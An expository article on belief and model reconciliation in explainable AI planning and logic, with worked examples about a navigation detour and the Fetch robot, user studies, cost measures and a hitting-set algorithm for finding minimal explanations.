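# Explanation as belief reconciliation between AI systems and humans: formal approaches and their limits

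## Two sets of beliefs and what an explanation is meant to do

Belief reconciliation is an approach to explanation in artificial intelligence that treats an explanation as a change to what a person believes. An AI system that has reached a conclusion compares the beliefs behind it with an estimate of what the person receiving the explanation believes. The system then works out what the person would have to learn or give up for the conclusion to follow from their own beliefs. Researchers developed the approach mainly in automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with choosing sequences of actions, where they call it model reconciliation. Others have since applied it to logic, dialogue and robotics.

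### The driver and the bridge

A navigation system recommends a detour. According to its data the bridge on the usual route is closed, and it works with the rule that if the bridge is closed, the detour is the route to take. The driver believes that the bridge is open. In the notation of propositional logic, where ¬ stands for "not" and → for "if … then", the case looks like this:

KBa = {closed, closed → detour}
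KBh = {¬closed}
φ = detour

KBa is the system's belief base, and KBh is the belief base that the system ascribes to the driver. A belief base is a finite list of statements that someone holds explicitly, without all the further statements that follow from them. The labels come from *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2022), which calls a belief base a "knowledge base" (KB) and uses a for the agent and h for the human. The statement that needs explaining, φ, is the explanandum.

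Two more definitions depend on the term "situation", which means one way of assigning true or false to each elementary statement. The example has two elementary statements, so there are four situations.

| closed | detour | Is all of KBa true? | Is all of KBh true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes | no |
| true | false | no | no |
| false | true | no | yes |
| false | false | no | yes |

A base entails a statement (written ⊨) if the statement is true in every situation in which the whole base is true. All of KBa is true only in the first row, where "detour" is also true, so KBa ⊨ detour. All of KBh is true in the last two rows. "Detour" is true in one of them and false in the other, so KBh entails neither "detour" nor "¬detour". The driver, as the system represents her, has no grounds for the detour but no opinion against it.

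A base is consistent if there is at least one situation in which all its statements are true. Each of the two bases is consistent on its own. But suppose the system tells the driver both statements in its base, and she adds them to what she already believes. Her base is now {¬closed, closed, closed → detour}, which is inconsistent because no row of the table has a "yes" in both columns.

In classical logic an inconsistent base is useless, because it entails everything. A base entails a statement if the statement is true in every situation where the base is true. An inconsistent base is true in no situation, so every statement meets this condition. The result can also be derived step by step. In the driver's enlarged base, "closed" entails "closed or detour", which together with "¬closed" entails "detour". The same steps also give "¬detour".

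This matters for any theory that defines an explanation by its result. If an explanation only had to make the human's base entail φ, the system could succeed by telling the driver "closed" without mentioning the rule that connects closure with the detour. The base would then contain a contradiction, from which any other recommendation would follow equally well, even a dangerous one. Vasileiou and colleagues prevent this in two ways. Under their definition, an inconsistent base entails nothing, and their update must remove whatever makes the human's base inconsistent. Here the update removes "¬closed" and leaves {closed, closed → detour}, which is consistent and entails "detour".

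Removing either "closed" or "¬closed" would restore consistency, so logic alone does not determine which should go. Removing "closed" would leave the driver without a reason to turn off. The definition removes her old belief, "¬closed", because it always keeps the incoming message, and whether it should do so is debatable.

Philosophers who study belief change often work instead with the belief set, which contains everything that follows logically from what a person believes. The driver's belief set includes "¬closed", "either the bridge is not closed or it is raining", and infinitely many other statements, so nobody has all of it in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) reports the philosopher Isaac Levi's answer that the set contains what a person is committed to believing, whether or not she believes it. The set's infinite size is also an obstacle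 for computing, and *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) cites this as a main reason why work on implementation turned to finite bases.

The difference between belief bases and belief sets also matters because two people can have the same belief set and still react differently to the same news. Suppose one driver holds {¬closed, ¬detour}, perhaps because a passenger has told her that the detour is a bad idea, and another holds {¬closed, ¬closed → ¬detour}. The same statements follow from both bases. When they learn that the bridge is closed, both drivers give up "¬closed". The first still rejects the detour, because that belief didn't depend on the bridge being open, while the second has lost her only ground for rejecting it. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the point with two observers of a vote in parliament.) Explaining the detour to the first driver therefore requires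 changing more of her beliefs, and a theory based only on belief sets would need some extra device to distinguish the two drivers.

Belief sets also handle contradiction badly. The only inconsistent belief set is the one that contains every sentence of the language, so an inconsistent belief set doesn't show which beliefs caused the contradiction. Inconsistent belief bases can differ from one another, so they can preserve this information. In the base {¬closed, closed, closed → detour}, for example, the first two statements visibly contradict each other, which anyone repairing the base needs to know.

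### Soliloquy and message

When a driver asks why she has to take the detour, the system could report its own reasoning, including the data on the bridge, the rule, and perhaps the travel times it compared. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call this a soliloquy. They object that earlier planning systems justified a plan in terms of the system's own model, and that the designers simply assumed this would help the human. They grant that it may work for an expert debugger who knows how the system works internally, but they think it hopeless for most people, whose model of the task differs from the system's.

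The alternative is a message chosen according to what the listener believes. In the bridge example, the two approaches give the same explanation because the driver lacks both of the system's statements. They differ for other drivers. A local who knows that a closed bridge means taking the detour, but has not heard about the closure, needs only "the bridge is closed". A visitor who has seen the barrier, but hopes to find a way round by the riverbank, needs only the rule about the detour. The soliloquy would be the same for both, and in a real navigation system, with thousands of road segments behind every route, it would also be very long.

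*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) makes the best-known argument that people explain things to each other in the second way. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of his four main findings is that explanations are social, meaning that people present them relative to what they believe about the listener's beliefs. Another is that explanations are contrastive. The driver's question is usually "why the detour and not the bridge?" rather than just "why the detour?", so describing how pleasant and well surfaced the detour is would not answer it.

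All this evidence is about humans talking to humans. Miller extends it to machines by arguing that people ascribe human-like traits to artificial agents and so will expect the same kind of explanation from them. This inference seems reasonable, but the survey does not test it. Later work often takes this premise as given. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026), for instance, applies it to agents trained by reinforcement learning, on the ground that a listener with different beliefs will not correctly understand an explanation drawn from the agent's own model. The paper leaves experiments on its explanations for future work.

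Differing beliefs are also only one reason a person may be puzzled. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020), a survey of the field, also covers the case in which the human has the right model but cannot do the computation. A driver may have all the system's facts about the road network and still be unable to see that this route is the fastest. She has no belief to correct, so she needs help with the inference, such as a comparison with the route she had in mind. The definition of entailment hides this difficulty because it counts every conclusion her belief base supports as one she has already drawn.

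The system could also deal with a mismatch by doing what the human expects instead of explaining. Chakraborti and colleagues discuss earlier planning research on this approach, but caution that it constrains the system's plans and may not always be feasible. In the bridge example, the system would have to direct the driver to the barrier.

### The human model

To fit a message to the driver, the system needs an estimate of what she believes. This estimate, KBh, is called the human model, and it can be wrong. She may have heard about the closure on the radio an hour ago and be wondering about the ferry. The system would then correct a belief she does not have and leave her question unanswered.

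Early formal work deliberately set this problem aside. The 2017 planning paper acknowledges that a system has no direct access to the human's model and would have to learn it, but assumes for the sake of argument that the model is available and in the same format as the system's own. Vasileiou and colleagues assume this too, and also that the system's model is correct and complete, so only the human's can contain mistakes. They explain in a footnote that "correct and complete" means the system believes its model to be the truth about the problem, but nothing in the formalism checks that belief against the world.

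Both assumptions fail in ordinary settings. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) deals with reports that one worker leaves for the next. The next worker may not have been chosen yet, has unknown prior knowledge, and cannot answer questions before the report is written. The paper therefore keeps the targeted update as a motivating ideal but does not model the recipient. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the system is right. It studies a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. When the robot explains that it cannot open a drawer because it believes the drawer is already open, the user can object that the drawer is closed, and the robot's model changes accordingly. The equivalent on the road is a driver who can see that a bridge is open while the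 navigation system relies on day-old data.

With the same robot, even comparing the two bases takes work. If a user asks about a "greenish cup" and the database lists a "green_mug", the two descriptions have no term in common, so the researchers use a language model to match them. The bridge example doesn't need this step because it stipulates that "closed" means the same thing in both bases.

"What the human believes" can mean what a driver thinks about a bridge or what she thinks her navigation system has recorded about it. She might be sure both that the bridge is open and that the system lists it as closed. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2024) define the human's knowledge base in the second way, as the human's approximation of the system's knowledge. This definition allows them to aim for the human to understand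 the system without having to agree with it.

### Where the idea came from

The idea has three sources. One, from psychology, is theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others while recognising that they may differ from one's own. This includes understanding that another person can be mistaken about a fact, as the driver is if the bridge really is closed. The term goes back to a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff. Descriptions of model reconciliation, including *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), still start with theory of mind.

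Belief revision, the study of how to take in new information that conflicts with old, came from both philosophy and computer science. In computer science, Jon Doyle built systems in the late 1970s that recorded which beliefs supported which others. Almeida and Casals note that a 1980 bibliography of about 250 papers, compiled by Doyle and Philip London, already listed explanation among the applications. In philosophy, the work of Levi and William Harper led up to a 1985 paper in which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out conditions that any rational change of belief should meet. Minimal change, the principle that a person should give up no more than the new information requires, is central to this tradition.

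The third precursor is explainable planning. AI researchers worked intensively on explanation in expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s, but interest then faded. When it returned, much of the attention went to classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Planning researchers had a different problem, because the best available plan can still look absurd to someone who understands the task differently. Chakraborti and colleagues formulated model reconciliation in 2017 to address this problem.

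### The questions about the driver

Three formal theories have developed from this idea, each starting from a different question about the bridge. The first question is what smallest correction to the driver's picture of the roads would make the detour the best route in it. The second is which of the system's statements to add to the driver's beliefs so that they entail "detour". The third is what exchange of questions and objections would let her understand why the system recommends the detour, even if she still believes the bridge is open.

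Four further questions either divide these theories or are difficult for all of them. When the driver's belief base contains both "closed" and "¬closed", which belief should she drop, and how many others with it? How can the system find out that she believes the bridge is open? Does the system have a stable belief about the bridge that it can report, and should that belief override hers? And if a false story about a collapsed bridge would get her to turn around sooner than the truth about a closed one, what makes the truth an explanation and the story only persuasion?

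## Explanation as the smallest correction to the human's model

On the planning account, the detour puzzles the driver because her picture of the roads contains a better route. Once the system corrects the error that matters, the one about the bridge, she can see that the detour is the quickest remaining route. Chakraborti and colleagues based their formal definition of an explanation on this idea.

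Chakraborti and colleagues argue that someone who understands the task as the system does, and can plan equally well, needs no explanation of the best plan, because she would have found it or an equally good one herself. If the plan looks wrong to someone who plans equally well, some difference between her model of the task and the system's must be responsible. The models may also differ in many ways that don't affect the plan, and the system can leave those differences uncorrected. They defend this selectiveness by pointing out that doctors tell patients less than they tell colleagues, and that schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's.

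Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, gives an example from search and rescue. A robot inside a damaged building and a commander outside it start with the same map. The robot finds debris on the shortest path and takes another route, which looks like a waste of time to the commander, whose map doesn't show the debris. The robot can explain the detour with one message saying that the shortest path is blocked. It could send its whole model instead, but that would be a lot to transmit and, more importantly for Kambhampati, hard for the commander to take in.

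### Planning models and edits to them

A planning model consists of a domain, an initial state and a goal. The domain lists the facts that can be true or false and the actions that can change them. Each action has a cost, preconditions (facts that must be true before the action can happen), and effects, which make some facts true and others false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. The cost of a sequence is the sum of the costs of its actions, or infinity if an action is impossible or the sequence doesn't reach the goal. A plan is optimal in a model if no other plan in that model has a lower cost.

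Let MR be the system's model (R for "robot") and MH the human model. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M. A model reconciliation problem then consists of the two models and a plan π* that is optimal for the system:

C(π*, MR) = C*(MR)

The plan calls for an explanation when C(π*, MH) > C*(MH), which means that the human model contains something cheaper.

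To compare the models, Chakraborti and colleagues break each one down into elementary features, such as "initially the block is at location 1" or "moving has the precondition that the arm is tucked". An edit adds or removes one feature in the human model. It may add only features that MR contains and remove only features that MR lacks, so every edit brings the human model closer to the system's. The researchers note that without this rule, the system could explain its plans with falsehoods. The driver's model needs only one edit, which removes the feature "initially the bridge is open". The same edit removes her old belief, so the contradiction between "closed" and "¬closed" never arises.

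An explanation is a set of edits. Under the loosest definition in the 2017 paper, the edits only have to narrow the gap between the cost of π* and the cost of the cheapest plan in the human model. A complete explanation closes the gap:

C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂), where M̂ is the human model after the edits

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a book on the research group's work, includes this stronger condition in its definition of an explanation.

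Requiring π* to be optimal in the human's corrected model, rather than only showing her that it works, helps answer the contrastive questions people usually ask, such as why the system chose this plan over another. If π* is optimal in that model, it is at least as good as any alternative she could construct there. Showing only that π* works could leave another error in her model that makes an impossible alternative look better.

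### The Fetch robot

The standard example concerns Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm and a torso that it can raise and lower. It has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso (crouch) before it moves, or it may topple over. Its task is to carry a block from one location to another, and its optimal plan has four steps: pick up the block, tuck, move, and put down the block.

The human model lacks three facts:

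- A: moving requires a tucked arm.
- B: moving requires a crouched robot.
- C: tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch.

Both models also contain a separate "crouch" action, which lowers the torso without tucking the arm. To the human, the tucking looks pointless, since picking up the block, moving and putting it down would complete the task in three steps.

Suppose the best plan is the one with the fewest actions. Three missing facts can be combined in eight ways, and one can evaluate the system's plan under each combination.

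| Facts added to the human model | Shortest plan in that model | The system's four-step plan |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 steps, no preparation | works, but one step too long |
| A | 4 steps, with "tuck" | optimal |
| B | 4 steps, with "crouch" | fails, because the torso stays up |
| C | 3 steps, no preparation | works, but one step too long |
| A and B | 5 steps, with "tuck" and "crouch" | fails, because the torso stays up |
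| A and C | 4 steps, with "tuck" | optimal |
| B and C | 4 steps, with "tuck" or "crouch" | optimal, but tied |
| A, B and C | 4 steps, with "tuck" | optimal |

Of the three facts, only A is enough on its own. "Moving requires a tucked arm" is therefore the minimally complete explanation, the shortest one that makes the plan optimal. The human still doesn't know B or C, but she now agrees with the plan.

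She could stop agreeing, though, if she later reads in the manual that the robot must crouch before it moves. She would then have A and B but still lack C, so she would think that tucking leaves the torso up. In her model, the robot would need five steps, and the plan she had accepted could not be carried out. Everything she has learned would be true, but the order in which she learned it would cause the problem.

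A monotonic explanation rules this out because it makes the plan optimal and keeps it optimal whichever of the remaining differences the human learns about later. In the table, every row containing the explanation's facts must be marked "optimal". Fact A alone fails because the plan is not optimal in the row for A and B. The pairs A and C, and B and C, both pass, since the only larger set containing either pair is the full one. No single fact passes, so the smallest monotonic explanation of Fetch's plan has two facts, while the models differ in three.

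The 2017 paper gives B and C as its monotonic explanation. This is correct when the actions have equal costs, but it depends on a tie, because the robot in the corrected model could just as well crouch without tucking. If crouching had a lower cost than tucking, the human could reasonably ask why the robot tucked its arm. The pair A and C avoids this problem. It also contains the one-fact explanation, so a system that began with A could later make its explanation monotonic by adding C. Sreedharan and colleagues use the Fetch robot to illustrate that a minimally complete explanation need not be part of a minimally monotonic one. This holds for B and C, but not for A and C.

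### Four requirements that pull apart

Chakraborti and colleagues compare five types of explanation by four requirements: completeness, monotonicity, conciseness and computability. Conciseness matters because a long explanation is harder to absorb, and computability is how easily the system can find the explanation. A model patch lists all differences between the two models, and a plan patch lists only those that concern actions in the plan. In the Fetch example the two patches are the same, since all three facts are about moving or tucking.

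| Type of explanation | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute | Facts for Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | no | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| Model patch | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| Minimally complete | yes | yes | no | uncertain | 1 |
| Minimally monotonic | yes | yes | yes | uncertain | 2 |
| Approximate minimally complete | no | yes | no | yes | 1 |

The "yes" for the plan patch's conciseness is generous, because such a patch can include facts that don't affect whether the plan is the best one. It can also leave out a fact that does. Suppose the driver wrongly believes that a ferry runs on Sundays. A plan patch will not mention the ferry, because the system's route doesn't use it, yet her belief about the ferry may be why the detour looks foolish to her.

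To find a minimally complete explanation, the system starts from the human model and tries small sets of edits before larger ones, until it reaches a model in which π* is optimal. It prioritizes edits that involve actions in its own plan or in the plan the human would expect.

The search for a monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction, starting from the system's model to find the largest set of differences that can safely go unmentioned. For Fetch, withholding C alone spoils the plan for a human who knows A and B, so the search can skip every larger set that includes C. Either A or B can be withheld, but not both, so the explanation can omit only one fact.

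Both searches must find an optimal plan in each candidate model they examine. The approximate method in the last row replaces this step with simpler checks. The system's plan must work in the edited model, and either its cost must be lower there than before the edits or the plan the human expected must no longer work. Each action in the system's plan must also contribute something that a later action or the goal needs. A plan can pass all these checks without being optimal, which is why the table lists the method as having no guarantee of completeness.

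The researchers tested the methods on four problems in each of three standard planning domains. They made the human models by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the system's model.

| Domain | Full difference | Minimally complete: size | Minimally monotonic: size | Minimally complete: seconds | Minimally monotonic: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 10 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 12–127 | 305–1,101 |
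| Rover | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 13–105 | 2,018–3,801 |
| Logistics | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 | 71–100 | 9–14 |

In BlocksWorld and Rover, a minimally complete explanation needed at most three of the ten differences. In Logistics, selecting the relevant facts left out at most one. Chakraborti and colleagues give a rule of thumb that monotonic explanations are longer than minimally complete ones, but their own figures show this only for BlocksWorld. In the other two domains both kinds are the same length, so the listener gets the guarantee against later surprises without having to take in more facts. Finding monotonic explanations took the system more computing time, except in Logistics, where leaving out almost any single fact broke the plan and the search soon ended.

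The search time grows steeply with the number of differences. For one BlocksWorld problem, finding a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences, 109 with five, 600 with seven and 6,850 with ten, or nearly two hours. Each new difference doubles the number of possible models. The approximate method was about as slow as the exact one in BlocksWorld and Rover. In two Logistics problems it cut the time from almost 100 seconds to 36, but the three facts it returned were incomplete, since a complete explanation needs at least five.

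People's misunderstandings are unlikely to resemble random deletions, so these results are better evidence of how fast the algorithms run than of how short an explanation for a real person could be.

### Explanations that people give and judge

In 2019, Chakraborti and colleagues published two studies with human participants, both set in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. The robot and its commander have different maps of a building because rubble has closed some passages and opened others.

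In one study, students played the robot and explained twelve plans to a teammate with an outdated map. For each plan, they saw both the true map and the teammate's map, and had to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal by marking changes on the outdated map. Twelve students had no further instructions, and another ten were told to use as little information as they could.

Without the extra instruction, participants mostly marked every difference between the maps, although the researchers had expected them to leave out irrelevant details unprompted. Those told to keep their explanations short mostly produced minimally complete ones. The researchers suggest that listing every difference was an easy choice because the maps differed in few places and nobody was short of time.

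This gives the theory partial support. People can find the smallest sufficient correction when asked to, and they rarely settled for a plan patch, which would have left open whether the plan was optimal. But the data don't fully support Sreedharan and colleagues' conclusion that people in many cases "naturally" calculate such explanations. The instructions told participants to explain by correcting a map, so the study could not show whether they would have chosen this form themselves. Most agreed afterwards that map corrections were necessary, but fewer thought them sufficient, and many added comments in their own words. Some compared the cost of the plan with that of particular alternatives. Others left out a correction that the teammate could infer from watching, such as that a corridor isn't blocked if the robot has already driven through it.

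In the other study, 27 participants played the commander. Each saw twelve maps and, for each, a plan from the robot, and had to decide whether the plan was optimal or merely workable. Participants earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. They lost no points for passing. To discourage guessing, the researchers threatened to deduct 400 points for accepting an impossible plan, although none of the plans were impossible. The robot's explanations came in three types (minimally complete, model patch and plan patch), assigned at random.

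Participants who asked for an explanation usually judged the plan correctly. They also noticed when a plan patch had shown only that the plan would work, which suggests that they followed the content of the explanation and did not simply trust the robot. However, everyone in the study could ask for explanations, so there was no comparison group that judged the same plans without them.

The results fit the theory less well on when people want an explanation. About 40% of the time, participants did not ask for one even though their own map contained a better route. If growing trust were the cause, this should have become more common as the game went on, but the researchers found no sign that it did. They attributed it mainly to people's limited ability to work out the consequences of what they know. A player who overlooks the better route has no reason to ask about it. Participants also asked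 for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was optimal on their own map. The scoring encouraged caution, but the researchers also took this as a sign that people find it hard to check a plan.

In a 2018 version of the report, Chakraborti and colleagues also give figures for doing what the human expects instead of explaining. The robot's own optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an explanation of 2.5 facts. Plans that matched the commander's expectations needed no explanation but had a cost of 16. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one fact. In these missions, explaining a little allowed much lower plan costs than conforming did, if one ignores the effort of the person who has to absorb the explanation.

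The theory measures that effort by counting facts, so it cannot distinguish between explanations of equal length. For Fetch, "A and C" and "B and C" tie at two facts each, though a person might find one of them much clearer. In *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation*, Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019) examined which explanations users prefer. Chakraborti and colleagues report in their 2020 survey of the field that users value theoretically equivalent corrections differently. A system that picks the shortest explanation therefore still needs a way to choose when several tie for shortest.

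### Later extensions

Some participants who explained plans had compared them with particular alternatives, and Sreedharan and colleagues describe a version of the theory in which the system does the same. The human names the alternatives, and the system looks for the smallest set of edits to her model that makes its own plan at least as good as any of them. If the commander wonders only about the east corridor, the robot can mention the rubble there and ignore every other route. This may shorten the explanation, but she can then name another alternative, so the exchange may take several rounds.

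Mir Md Sajid Sarwar's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, applies model reconciliation to tasks that have no solution, in systems that combine discrete actions with continuous change, such as a warehouse robot or a controller for the water level in a tank. The human believes that a plan exists, and the explanation has to show why none does. The method traces the sequences of discrete steps that might lead to the goal and tests whether the continuous quantities allow them. When they don't, it uses linear programming to isolate an irreducible infeasible set, a group of constraints that cannot all hold together but could if any one of them were removed. Such a set is minimal in much the same sense as a minimally complete explanation, since every member is needed for the conclusion.

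Sarwar first published this method in 2023. A newer part of the thesis, published as an article in October 2025, explains unsolvable tasks by breaking them into smaller ones at waypoints that any solution would have to pass through. This is closer to helping someone with an inference than to correcting her beliefs. In hybrid systems, unlike in Fetch, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists, so a planner's failure to find one does not prove that there is none. The thesis therefore looks for proofs that no plan exists within fixed bounds.

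### What the theory assumes

The guarantees in the table of explanation types depend on three assumptions. Two of them, that the system knows the human model and that its own model is correct, appeared in the bridge example. The first is most plausible in settings like search and rescue, where everyone starts with the same blueprint, which is partly why Chakraborti and colleagues chose that setting for their studies. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024), which applies the approach to uncertain knowledge, still treats the system's model as the ground truth. If that model is wrong, the same search will find the smallest change to the human's model that passes the error on.

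The remaining assumption is that the human can plan as well as the system. The definition of a complete explanation, like that of entailment, assumes that she sees everything that follows from her model. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that people are not perfectly rational planners, but argue that the studies show the explanations are useful anyway. The study with the 27 commanders supports this claim for small maps, where a player can compare the few available routes by eye. The clearest evidence against the assumption also comes from that study, in the 40% of cases where players did not ask about a plan that their own map should have made them doubt.

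The assumption that the human can check whether a plan is optimal is harder to defend for larger problems. Chakraborti and colleagues identify this check, which a complete explanation leaves to the human, as the biggest bottleneck in their own search. They suggest allowing for weaker planners by requiring only that the system's plan be close to optimal in the human model, or among the best few. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest simplifying the problem or showing the human a specific alternative and its cost. To choose well among these aids, a system would need a model of how the person reasons as well as what she believes, and Sreedharan and colleagues judge that the field is still far from having one.

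## Explanation as a transfer of formulas between knowledge bases

The planning account requires a plan, a cost and a description of actions to define an explanation. Vasileiou and colleagues require only that the system's knowledge base entails some statement φ and the human's does not (KBa ⊨ φ and KBh ⊭ φ). The statement can be "this plan has the lowest cost", "take the detour", or anything else expressible in logic. An explanation is a set of formulas that the system passes from its knowledge base to the human's.

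Plans remain the main application. A knowledge base describes a planning problem through time-stamped statements, such as "the tank is full at step 0" and "if someone switches the generator on at step 0, it runs at step 1". Further statements rule out simultaneous actions and changes without a cause. A plan of n steps is valid if, in at least one situation, its actions take place and the goal is true at step n. A valid plan is optimal if the goal is false at every earlier step in every situation, so that no shorter plan exists. The difference between a condition on at least one situation and a condition on all of them affects what the theory can guarantee.

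### Supports, updates and explanations

The 2022 theory has three definitions:

- A support of φ is a subset ε of KBa that entails φ by itself. It is minimal if no smaller part of it does so.
- An update of KBh with ε adds all of ε and removes a set γ of the human's other statements, so that the result is consistent. In symbols, the new base is (KBh ∪ ε) \ γ, where γ ⊆ KBh \ ε.
- An explanation is a support ε for which the updated base entails φ.

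Vasileiou and colleagues illustrate them with this system:

KBa = {a, b, a → c, a ∧ b → c}
φ = c

The letters in the formulas have no meaning of their own, but they can be applied to the example of the driver and the bridge. Here a can stand for "the bridge is closed", b for "the ferry is out of service" and c for "take the detour", while ∧ means "and". The system then has one rule under which a closed bridge is enough to justify the detour, and a more cautious rule that also requires the ferry to be out of service.

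Suppose the driver knows only about the bridge, so KBh = {a}. There are two minimal supports for c, {a, a → c} and {a, b, a ∧ b → c}. Either can serve as the explanation, because adding it to {a} causes no contradiction and the result entails c. The whole of KBa is also an explanation, but not a minimal one.

Now suppose that she also believes the ferry is running, so KBh = {a, ¬b}. If the system sends {a, a → c}, her base becomes {a, ¬b, a → c}, which is consistent and entails c. She takes the detour but still believes the ferry is running. If the system sends {a, b, a ∧ b → c}, the new base contains both b and ¬b, so the update has to remove ¬b. When a contradiction doesn't single out one belief, the definition leaves open which of the human's beliefs to remove, and Vasileiou and colleagues say only that one would want to remove few.

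The two supports also differ in how much they commit the driver to. Of the eight situations possible with three letters, {a, a → c} is true in two, because the claim about the ferry can be either true or false, while {a, b, a ∧ b → c} is true in only one. Vasileiou and colleagues call a support "general" if no other support is true in all the same situations and at least one more, so only {a, a → c} qualifies.

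The definitions don't require an explanation to be informative. If the system's base also contained the statement c, {c} would be a support, and telling the driver "take the detour" would count as explaining why she should take it. Vasileiou and colleagues compare this to a parent's "because I said so". They would avoid such explanations in most cases, but accept them where φ is simply a fact the human has missed.

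### What the cost functions count

To choose among explanations, the system needs a measure of their cost. Vasileiou and colleagues propose three:

- C1 counts the formulas in ε.
- C2 counts only the formulas in ε that the human does not already have.
- C3 counts the literals in ε, that is, the occurrences of elementary statements or their negations. The rule a → c has two.

All three favour {a, a → c} for the driver who knows about the bridge, but they can differ for other listeners. For example, a local might know that the ferry is out of service and know the cautious rule, but not have heard about the bridge. Her base would be {b, a ∧ b → c}.

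| Explanation | C1 | C2 if KBh = {a} | C2 if KBh = {b, a ∧ b → c} | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, a → c} | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| {a, b, a ∧ b → c} | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| all of KBa | 4 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

For the local, C2 ranks the longer support higher, because "the bridge is closed" is the only part of it that is new to her. C1 and C3 rank {a, a → c} higher for every listener, because neither takes the human's knowledge base into account. This is a little odd in a theory intended to replace explanations that ignore the listener.

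None of the three measures counts what the human has to give up. They give the same values for the driver who believes in the ferry as for the driver with no opinion about it, although one of the explanations removes one of the first driver's beliefs. The planning account does count removals, because it treats them like any other edit. The logical theory could do the same, since its definition of a cost function allows other measures, but Vasileiou and colleagues do not propose one that counts removals.

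### Relying on what the human already believes

The driver who knows that the bridge is closed needs to hear only the rule a → c. By the 2022 definition this rule is not an explanation, because it does not entail c without "the bridge is closed". Yet the search algorithm in the same article would return it. The algorithm builds its candidates only from formulas that the human lacks and tests whether her updated base entails φ, without checking that the candidate is a support. In the article's main worked example, about a generator, the explanation likewise depends on the initial state, which the human already knows, to prove that no shorter plan exists.

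A slightly older definition fits this practice better. In *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2021) allow the support to draw on both bases and then minimise the update, the part of the support that the human does not yet have. In the example, the support is {a, a → c}. The human already has a, so the system needs to send only {a → c}.

The saving has a price. A system that sends {a → c} relies on its estimate that the driver knows about the closure. If she doesn't, she has a rule that she cannot apply. The support {a, a → c} would work for her anyway, because it contains everything the conclusion needs. (The 2021 definition also allows a conclusion to rest on a false belief of the driver's, though a variant for planning excludes this by using only beliefs that the system shares.)

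The two views of explanation are therefore less alike than the 2022 article suggests when it calls a minimal support equivalent to a minimally complete explanation in planning. A support can repeat things that the human knows, whereas a planning explanation lists only differences between the models. The 2021 update is closer to a planning explanation.

### The hitting-set algorithm

The 2021 method finds the smallest update by testing for contradiction. A base entails c exactly when adding ¬c to it produces a contradiction, so the system looks for the fewest statements that would leave the driver unable to reject the detour without contradicting herself.

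In the example, the driver knows a, and the system could tell her any of three statements: b, a → c, and a ∧ b → c. Suppose she rejects the detour and so holds ¬c. She cannot accept all three statements. A correction set is a minimal set of statements that the system would have to withhold to keep her beliefs consistent. One such set is {b, a → c}. If the system withholds these two statements, she can accept the more cautious rule, a ∧ b → c, and still reject the detour.

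Any successful message must include at least one statement from every correction set. Otherwise the whole message would lie among the statements that she can accept while rejecting the detour. A collection of statements that includes at least one member of each set is a hitting set, and this gives the algorithm its name. It proceeds as follows:

1. Find the smallest hitting set for the correction sets collected so far. At the start there are none, so the candidate is the empty message.
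2. Test whether the human, given this message, could still reject φ consistently.
3. If she could, find a correction set that the candidate misses, add it to the collection and return to step 1.
4. If she could not, stop. The candidate is the smallest update.

| Round | Candidate message | Can she still reject the detour? | New correction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | yes | {b, a → c} |
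| 2 | {b} | yes | {a → c, a ∧ b → c} |
| 3 | {a → c} | no | none needed |

In round 2 the algorithm could also have chosen a → c, which would have ended the search at once. Choosing b only delays the result, because the failure produces a second correction set, and a → c is the only statement in both sets.

The result is the smallest possible message because every successful message must include at least one formula from each correction set in the collection, and the algorithm always picks the smallest set of formulas that does. It rarely needs to find all the correction sets, which avoids much of the computation.

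If the two bases contradict each other, the algorithm repairs the human's base before it looks for a message. For the driver who believes in the ferry, it deletes ¬b from the human model and only then finds the message {a → c}. The deletion was unnecessary, because that message is compatible with ¬b. It happens because the algorithm compares her beliefs with the system's entire base before determining which formulas the message will contain.

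### Why the update always succeeds, and when it does not

By the 2022 definition, an explanation has to be a support, and the human's updated base has to entail φ. In classical logic, any support automatically meets both requirements:

1. The update removes only statements outside ε, so the new base contains all of ε.
2. Every situation in which the new base is true is therefore one in which ε is true.
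3. Since ε entails φ, φ is true in all of these situations.
4. The new base is consistent, so φ does not follow merely from a contradiction. A consistent result is always possible, because removing all the human's other beliefs would leave ε, which is itself consistent.

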